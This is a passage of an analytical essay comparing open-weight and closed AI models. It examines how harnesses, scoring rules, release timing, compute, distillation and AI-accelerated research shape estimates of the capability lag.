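Some reported effects are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a smaller version of the benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of only 0 to 8 points, although tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Much of the disagreement may be because they compared harnesses built for coding, while the 34% score came from a general-purpose one.

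Testing every model in the same harness can still favor some models over others. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks, first in Anthropic's Claude Code and then in other harnesses. Opus was already in its own developer's harness, and moving the other two to theirs raised Kimi's average by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 1.9. The shared harness had therefore overstated how far Kimi trailed, but the three models kept the same order in every harness.

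An open-weight model may also do better in a closed developer's harness. In an experiment on ten AgencyBench scenarios, Li and colleagues found that closed models did best in their own developers' harnesses. But the open-weight GLM-4.6 improved by 10.6% when moved from the benchmark's harness to Anthropic's. They suggest that its developer, Z.ai, may have trained it to work with Anthropic's tools.

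Giving each model its best harness is difficult. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied across three benchmarks, while Kimi did best in the same harness on all of them. An evaluator who tries many harnesses and keeps the highest score also risks tuning the system to the test.

The scoring rule can change which group is ahead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark on detecting cyberattacks. Under the original rule, the median open-weight model led the median closed model by 0.63 to 0.43 on one stage and by 0.92 to 0.80 on another. Under the new rule, the median closed model led on both, by 0.70 to 0.63 and by 0.96 to 0.84. The best open-weight and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every stage, too close to rank, so the reversal applies to typical models, not the best ones.

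### Token limits, compressed weights and safeguards

CAISI limits how many tokens an agent may use, and it counts some tokens more heavily than others:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input grows quickly because an agent rereads much of the record of its earlier steps at every new step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 different ones and processes 10 million in total uses 492,000 weighted tokens, almost all of the 500,000 that CAISI allows on SWE-bench Verified. A model that needs more tokens to solve a problem will reach the limit sooner, and can fail a problem it would have solved with a higher limit.

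To check whether a higher token limit would change its estimate of the lag, AISI raised the limit on its short hacking exercises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 exercises instead of 70. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so its estimate didn't change. But AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

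Evaluators also have to choose which version of the weights to run. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed. Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own customers. To check whether compression had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. But Moonshot AI warns that short tests can miss the effects of compression, and it uses tests with very long answers to find them. CAISI's check therefore doesn't rule out some loss of performance on long agentic tasks.

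CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters, as it did in the later Kimi K3 tests, but the public can't use those models that way. GLM-5.2 has no external filters when people run it on their own hardware, and it didn't refuse any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. On such tasks, safeguards make the gap in what the public can get from each kind of model smaller than the gap in ability.

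### Saturated tests

When scores are close to 100%, small errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, although Mythos Preview is far ahead on harder tests.

| CAISI tests | GLM-5.2 average | GPT-5.5 average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 97.3 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| All nine tests | 70.6 | 82.2 | 11.6 |
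| ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench | 34.1 | 63.1 | 28.9 |

The measured gap between these two models can be 1 point or 29, depending on the tests. A simple average of all nine tests gives a gap of about 12 points, but it would shrink if CAISI added more easy tests. Item response theory reduces this problem, though it still needs enough hard tasks to tell the best models apart, and these are difficult to keep in supply. An Epoch AI researcher says in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that most benchmarks now last only months before models saturate them.

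### Unfamiliar tasks

Nathan Lambert, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), thinks that Chinese developers of open-weight models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to benchmark training alone. Lambert considers the models strong but less able to handle unfamiliar tasks. They are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly good on many other tests. They also handle long inputs less well, so users have to restart their agents more often.

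CAISI's results for ARC-AGI-2 fit this view. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. On graduate-level science questions, a much more familiar kind of test, the same three models scored 90%, 91% and 96%. But the science test is nearly saturated, which accounts for some of the contrast.

Open-weight models could lag further behind on private tests because they are weaker on unfamiliar tasks, even if no model trained on test questions. Private tests often contain unusual problems, and a model with a narrower range of training would do worse on them even if every question were public. This would also explain how Kimi K3 could rank third on Vals AI's private tests, which cover common professional work. An evaluator could separate the effects of secrecy and unfamiliarity by building a set of familiar tasks and a set of unfamiliar ones, then publishing half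 of each. Open-weight models should fall further behind on the unpublished half of both sets if secrecy matters most, and on the unfamiliar tasks in both halves if unfamiliarity does.

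## How release dates change the measured gap

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot AI opened access to it on 23 October 2026. The same model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The 64-day and 93-day figures come from Raschka, and the 52-day figure is counted from the same starting date. Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat an open-weight model's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built with item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale.

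### A lag that grows by a day every day

The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The comparison then moves to a more recent closed model, and the lag drops at once. A graph of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model had passed it, the lag would have reached 194 days on 3 November and fallen to 64 the next day. The real peak may have been lower, because GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out between those dates and did at least as well as K3 on another Artificial Analysis index.

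The measured gap depends heavily on which days are averaged. For the same two models, the gap averages 80 days (2.6 months) on the two release days, but up to 129 days (4.2 months) across every day from 27 July to 3 December. The release-day average measures how quickly developers catch up, while the daily average measures how old the best downloadable model's abilities are on a typical day.

Frequent releases lower the daily average lag even if each new model is no closer to the frontier. If every record-setting open-weight model is 80 days behind when it comes out, releasing one every 40 days instead of every 100 lowers the daily average from about 130 days to about 100.

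### What one closed release did to the scores

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag that day was 69 days and would have been the same without Fable 5.2, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. A closed release can widen the score gap immediately, but it affects this kind of lag only later, if open-weight developers take longer to reach the new score.

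The score gap is harder to follow on the better-known Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in it. The table shows three versions from 2026.

| Version | Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | 16 June | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 12 |
| v4.1 | 24 July | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Kimi K3: 57 | 4 |
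| v4.3 | September | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| v4.3 | 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| v5 | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| v5 | 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 19 |

The scores for June come from Artificial Analysis (2026), those for July from its *Opus 5* (2026), and those for September from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3*. Willison reported the scores for 23 October. The table includes both Kimi models from the day customers could first use them, 11 or 12 days before anyone could download them.

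Within a version, the gap narrowed twice and widened once. It narrowed after Moonshot released a model and widened after Anthropic did. Measurements ending in late October and in mid-November would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the gap was narrowing or widening.

The gap grew from 3 points to 12 between 23 and 27 October without any new model. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several tests in v5 of its index, and 60% of the index now uses private questions or withheld answers. The leaders were furthest apart on two of the new tests. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of difficult questions across many subjects, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of agentic research tasks, they scored 59% and 34%. If the index is a plain weighted average, these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points, although they carry a quarter of the weight.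 Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index.

Comparing scores from different versions can also understate a gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch score of 55 is 10 points below Fable 5.2's 65, but the difference on v5 is 19 points. The measured gap between the same two models can change too. Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 4 points on v4.1 and by 7, or 51 to 44, in the later comparison *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

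Fable 5.2 accounts for only part of the rise from 12 to 19. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so the gap was probably already above 12 when Fable 5.2 came out. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also gives the score of 65 on a slightly revised version, v5.0.1. Small revisions can change scores slightly, as when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August and Opus 5 went from 61 to 63.

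The gap also changed when a developer published the weights of an existing model. On 27 October, the best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Eight days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best downloadable score rose by 14 points.

### Average lags since 2023

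In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months.

That rise is too small to establish a trend. Before rounding, the earlier average was 3.5 months, and its 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes four. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two estimates, and the older method tends to give a lower figure. On the other hand, Epoch AI noted in 2025 that some recent open-weight models had too few test results to be scored, which made the gap at the time look larger than it was.

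The averages also include periods with no lag. Epoch AI found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at release.

The contradiction comes from different rules about ties. Llama scored 128.1 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0, which Epoch AI treats as a tie, so it counts the lag as zero until a clearly better closed model appeared. Raschka instead counts from the day a closed model first reached Llama's level, which OpenAI's GPT-4o did with a score of 128.4 when it came out 71 days before Llama. Under Raschka's rule, an open-weight model that ties with the best closed model can still have a lag, and that lag keeps growing even if no closed developer releases anything better.

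| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag that day, on the Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Raschka's lags run from about two to six months, but the six-month figure is for Ergo, which didn't set an open-weight record because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher. Ergo's lag shows how far American open-weight developers trail. Without Ergo, the range is about two to four months, and the lag rises from the first model to the second and then falls.

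*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only record-setting releases, 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracks. It scores them all on v4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The lag has clearly narrowed from its peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It fell to a low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

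### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis considers it a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models, because every benchmark eventually saturates. It divides that history into three eras, each with its own tests.

| Era | What the models had to do | Tests SemiAnalysis names |
|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | Answer short questions, write single functions | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro |
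| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Solve hard problems by thinking at length | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Write software, research online, do office work | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE |

SemiAnalysis chose the tests by popularity and what it calls personal taste. It kept Humanity's Last Exam despite known faults because nothing similar could replace it, and left out the popular SWE-bench Pro because DeepSWE measures much the same thing. For the agentic era, it preferred newer tests, which models are less likely to have memorised. It ran most of the tests itself.

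The composite score is a plain average across the tests, with each test scaled so that the era's best result is 100. If the best model on a test scores 40%, a model that scores 20% gets 50 points on that test.

Dividing each score by the best result on that test gives hard tests more influence than they have in a raw average. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B scores 80% and 28%. A has the higher raw average, 55% to 54%. If the best results are 100% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one, B has the higher normalised average, 75% to 70%. The date on which an open-weight model catches up with a closed one can therefore depend on how the scores are normalised.

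In SemiAnalysis's account, each era starts when a closed developer finds a new method and uses it to train a model that jumps ahead. Other developers then work out the method and copy it. The early-scaling era began with Meta's Llama 2 about 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the reasoning era began with DeepSeek R1 about 12 points behind OpenAI's o1. The two gaps come from different tests with different reference scores, so R1 was not necessarily closer to o1 in ability than Llama 2 was to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

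Catch-up times are easier to compare, and each is roughly half the one before. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after OpenAI released that model to developers in March 2023. An updated R1 closed the first gap of the reasoning era in 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

Whether the gap halves depends on which model marks the start of each era. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2 came out. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the gap shrinks by about 30% between the last two eras, from 8.5 months to six.

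The first interval may also be too long, because SemiAnalysis compares only the models it selects as leaders. Epoch AI's 2025 scores put Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Qwen2-72B came out in June 2024, six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B.

Closed developers have also sped up. SemiAnalysis gives their average time between releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 closed releases. By that count, open-weight models were no closer to the frontier when they caught up in the agentic era than in the first. The count is only a rough check, because a developer that releases more often probably advances less each time. Still, open-weight models can match an era's first closed model in half the time without being any closer to the latest one.

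SemiAnalysis also doubts that its own scores are a good guide to usefulness. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the company's agentic tests, but the staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index. He found that the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and that the line would reach zero around 3 December 2026.

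On that day, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. All open-weight models also trailed the frontier on the Intelligence Index, where Fable 5.2 led by 19 points.

The lag on the Intelligence Index continued to shrink for a while. Kimi K3 scored 57 on v4.1, and the first closed model at that level, Fable 5, was released 48 days before K3's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on v4.3. The first closed model to reach that score was Opus 5.5, which took first place on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 43 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The lag at release had fallen to about six weeks, less than half of GLM-5.2's 3.4 months.

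A straight line was a poor way to forecast the lag. Extended past 3 December, the line gives a negative lag, which would mean that open-weight models had taken the lead, and nothing in the method explains why they would. Even a constant lag of zero would be very hard to sustain, because open-weight developers would have to match each new closed-model record on the day it appeared.

Dborin didn't believe the forecast either, and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period, because the lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two while the lag on most of the other benchmarks grew moderately.

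This result fits what happened later better than the straight line does. Coding makes up a large share of many agentic tests, so an index with more coding tends to show open-weight models catching up. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to v5, it gave science a quarter of the weight and added research tasks on which open-weight models did badly, and the gap immediately widened.

### Why the trends point in different directions

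| Series | What it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average lag on the ECI, 2023–2025 and early 2026 | Slightly up, from 3 months to 4 |
| Raschka | Lag on release days, Progress Index | Up, then down |
| yaroslavvb | Lag on release days, Intelligence Index v4.1 | Down from 9.8 months to 3.4 |
| SemiAnalysis | Time to pass the first closed model of an era | Down by about half each time |
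| Dborin, one index | Monthly lag on the Intelligence Index | Down towards zero |
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks | Average of the monthly lags | Flat, just under 5 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the winter of 2024–2025, for which the series give very different gaps for the same models. DeepSeek V3 is 9.8 months behind in yaroslavvb's data, which pair it with Claude 3 Opus. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, V3 is well ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the earliest closed models to outscore it are OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released 3.5 months before V3. A series that ends at 3.4 months slopes steeply down if it starts at 9.8 months but is flat if it starts at 3.5.

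DeepSeek R1, released a month after V3, has the same problem. It was 34 days behind on the ECI and 130 days behind on the Progress Index. Compared with the 34-day lag, nearly every later lag appears to show the gap widening, but Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro appear to show steady progress if the baseline is 130 days.

Scores for older models are less reliable when the index consists of today's tests. According to yaroslavvb's page, models from 2023 score so low on v4.1 that their order is partly noise. The page leaves out one small model that the index had wrongly ranked as the open-weight leader of early 2024. The same problem could affect DeepSeek V3, though less severely. SemiAnalysis avoids it by using tests from each period, but has only three data points.

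None of these series supports the claim that the gap has widened steadily since 2023. The growth found in the 17-benchmark study starts from January 2025, when R1's lag was unusually small. The steepest declines are also doubtful, because they start from the most disputed scores or rest on three comparisons. The evidence best fits a lag that has varied between about one and six months since mid-2024 and differs more between subjects than between years.

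### Models that developers hold back

All of these lags compare public releases, but developers often finish a model months before the public can use it. The time between two finished models follows from the release dates and the two delays:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open-weight developer's delay

SemiAnalysis says OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. For Claude Mythos, it assumes training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. On that assumption, counting from the end of training makes the gap 289 days, or more than nine months, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back after training it.

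When a closed developer delays a release, the measured lag is shorter than the true one. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its own four-month average may be too low, since closed developers don't always release their best models. Their reasons include safety, competition and cost. The calculation also leaves out any model that a company uses only internally.

A delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects the trend only if the delay changes over time. If closed developers had cut theirs from 218 days to 114, the lag between closed and open-weight releases would have grown by 104 days, even if open-weight developers had kept finishing their models the same number of days after closed ones. Longer safety testing of closed models would instead make open-weight models seem to catch up. SemiAnalysis rejects this objection to its trend, arguing that long delays are nothing new. Its two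 examples, GPT-4 and Mythos, support that reply, although neither is among the models it used to measure catch-up times.

Developers sometimes announce a model long before releasing it. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The announcement is evidence that the ability existed in December, but outsiders couldn't test it until April, and the released version may have differed from the one announced.

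Partial releases make it harder to measure the best closed models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards sent about 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks to the older Opus 4.8. The resulting score of 60 reflects what customers got but may understate the underlying model's ability. Fable 5 was also unavailable for a time soon after its release in June. Including it would have widened the gap on 16 June from 12 points to 16.

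Delays by open-weight developers have the opposite effect. Moonshot delayed the weights for the two Kimi models by 11 and 12 days, and Z.ai planned a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. These developers already had a finished model, so using the date the weights appear makes them look slower than they are. But using the date the interface opens understates the lag for anyone who needs to download the model.

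Measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag as 52 days instead of 64 shortens it by almost a fifth. The same 12-day difference would matter little if the lag were a year.

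## What could widen or narrow the gap

The lag has varied between about one and six months since mid-2024, so anyone predicting that it will keep growing has to identify a cause that is new or getting stronger. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects that the lack of a growing margin was surprising, given how much more compute closed developers have for training and research.

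### Ten times the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an April essay by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion and its yearly growth at fourfold, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

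Developers use most of their compute for experiments to learn which methods keep working as models get larger. A developer with ten times the compute can test more ideas, train bigger models and serve more customers.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests a reason why this hasn't produced a larger lead. Performance may rise with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. A constant ratio of compute then gives a constant gap in ability, and a simple formula converts it into time:

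lag = log(compute ratio ÷ followers' efficiency advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

If the leader has ten times the compute and its compute grows fourfold a year, the follower is 20 months behind. If the follower gets five times as much out of each chip, the lag falls to six months. If the leader's compute then keeps growing fourfold a year while the follower's grows threefold, the lag widens from six months to 8.5 after a year. This calculation leaves out improvements in method that both sides share, which would shorten all three lags. Spending is also only a rough guide to the compute used for training.

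Larger budgets widen the gap only if the leaders' budgets grow faster than the followers'. Ho found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had barely changed. Ho expects the compute gap to grow in the near term, because American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while Chinese developers face export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has also suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

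Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which Epoch AI points out can't continue forever. Once they hold a much larger share of that compute, their growth will depend on how fast the world makes chips. Reaching that point could take a few years, too late to help open-weight developers in 2027.

### Learning from a stronger model

Ho asks whether each way of saving compute helps followers more than leaders. If both gain equally, a tenfold difference stays tenfold.

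Inventing better methods does not favor followers over leaders. Followers have produced important methods, and a shortage of chips pushes them to take risks. But leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, does better. Only a follower has a rival's stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or some four billion tokens, to train smaller Qwen models:

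| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's skill at competition mathematics but lost much of its ability on hard science questions. Distillation can therefore look more effective on one benchmark than it is in general.

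Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It alleges that MiniMax collected at least ten million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, ten million exchanges would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the amount in the R1 experiment. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. In the calculation above, a fivefold reduction shortens the lag to six months, although there is little evidence for any particular figure.

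Lambert gives distillation less weight, arguing in his August essay *GLM-5.3* that it isn't the main reason Chinese developers keep up. He doesn't expect a crackdown on it to be decisive. Agentic skill increasingly comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. A model that copies another's successful server repair gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Ho agrees that distillation can't replace this kind of training.

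Closed developers can also limit access to their models' outputs. Interconnects (2026) predicted that they would delay API access to their best models, partly to prevent distillation. But the August essay mentions research showing simple ways to extract a frontier model's hidden reasoning, and Lambert is puzzled that American labs haven't blocked these methods.

### Published methods

Chinese developers publish many of their methods and build on one another's work. According to Business Wire, Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long inputs without losing performance on them. Z.ai described its own training process in *GLM-5* (2026). It trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens, mostly favouring code and reasoning early on. It then used long records of agentic work to extend the length of text the model could handle from 4,000 to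 200,000 tokens, before post-training.

When an open-weight developer publishes its methods, other developers can use them without paying for the failed experiments behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic can use them too, but they publish much less in return. Open publication therefore helps open-weight developers keep up with each other more than it helps them catch up with the leaders.

Other developers can still reconstruct some closed methods without a published description. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 and used perhaps a tenth as much training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

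Open-weight developers are unlikely to eliminate the lag without a breakthrough of their own, because copying a closed model takes time. Ho considers a hypothetical follower that knows exactly how to reproduce a new closed model on the day it comes out. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

### Second-hand training environments

A reinforcement learning environment contains a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic check of the result. For example, the task might be to repair a broken website, with a test that shows whether it works again. Specialist companies build these environments and sell them to AI developers. Lambert reports that leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments, and that trailing labs buy them later at a steep discount, after the first buyers have covered much of the development cost.

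This meets Ho's test better than published methods do, because only those who wait get the discount. American data companies are among those selling to Chinese labs, although Lambert says the size of that market is very uncertain.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain from this kind of training. Z.ai changed only the post-training of GLM-5.2, using more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Its model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores:

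| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 | 26.5 | 5.8 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 45.8 | 19.6 | −2.4 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Z.ai ran many of the tests itself, but outside evidence supports a large improvement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model effectively tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

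The gains were less impressive on unfamiliar tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October, GLM-5.3 scored 26 points below the best closed model. Lambert says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail, which closes the gap faster on those benchmarks than on others. GLM-5.3 can't process images, and Lambert thinks this narrower focus helped its scores. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether open-weight models can catch up at multimodal work.

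Both open-weight and closed developers can extend their post-training. Doing so narrows the gap only while open-weight developers have more left to gain from it, or can buy new training environments soon after closed developers do.

### Private data and paying customers

Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close to closed models in coding, because code is unusually easy to learn from. GitHub holds huge amounts of it, and a computer can check whether a program works. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle as developers move into accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private and the work often involves specialised software.

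Customers supply a second kind of private data. When an accountant rejects an agent's spreadsheet and explains the mistake, the agent's developer can train on the exchange if its terms with the customer allow it. Lambert thinks closed labs may train on such feedback continuously. They also have far more of it. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August, while Z.ai had reportedly reached $1 billion.

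Open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot get some user feedback because they also sell access to their own models, but they lose feedback from customers who download the weights or use another host. Lambert also notes that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If improvement comes to depend on user data, a developer that releases sooner will start collecting it sooner.

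There is little evidence yet that professional work is widening the gap. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks that Artificial Analysis runs itself, GLM-5.3 scored 1769, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1743 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1730. Kimi K3 also did well, placing third on Vals AI's private tests of finance, law and other professions. Lambert acknowledges that evidence in these fields is very limited. He may still be right about work that requires a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators can rarely reproduce.

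### AI that speeds up its developer's research

Before anyone else has access to its best model, a closed developer can use it to write code, run experiments and improve the next one. In April, Ho called this a wildcard that could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

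Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If Anthropic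 is right, part of its advantage lies in methods that rivals could copy if they knew about them.

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

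The two findings can both be true, since they concern different companies, and METR tracked the models' scores while Google looked at the whole research process. Together they suggest that a large closed developer doesn't automatically get a speed-up of this size. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but it may describe more recent work.

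A private speed-up by closed developers would increase the forward-looking lag much more than the backward-looking lag. In early 2026, the ECI gap was 8 points and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. If closed developers doubled their pace to 28 points a year and open-weight developers stayed at 14, the gap would be 22 points after a year. The backward-looking lag would then be only a little over nine months, but an open-weight model would need almost 19 months to match a closed model released at the end of that year.

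METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, so a year of divergence should already be visible. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the public frontier when its weights came out in November 2026. Either open-weight developers have sped up too, or the public tests and releases miss much of Anthropic's progress. The first explanation is plausible, because Chinese labs can also use coding agents, including their own. In early 2026, Interconnects called it "overblown" to claim that self-improvement would give closed labs an unassailable lead. METR's finding makes that view harder to defend, but one good year of open-weight releases is still evidence against such a lead.

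### Remote access to chips

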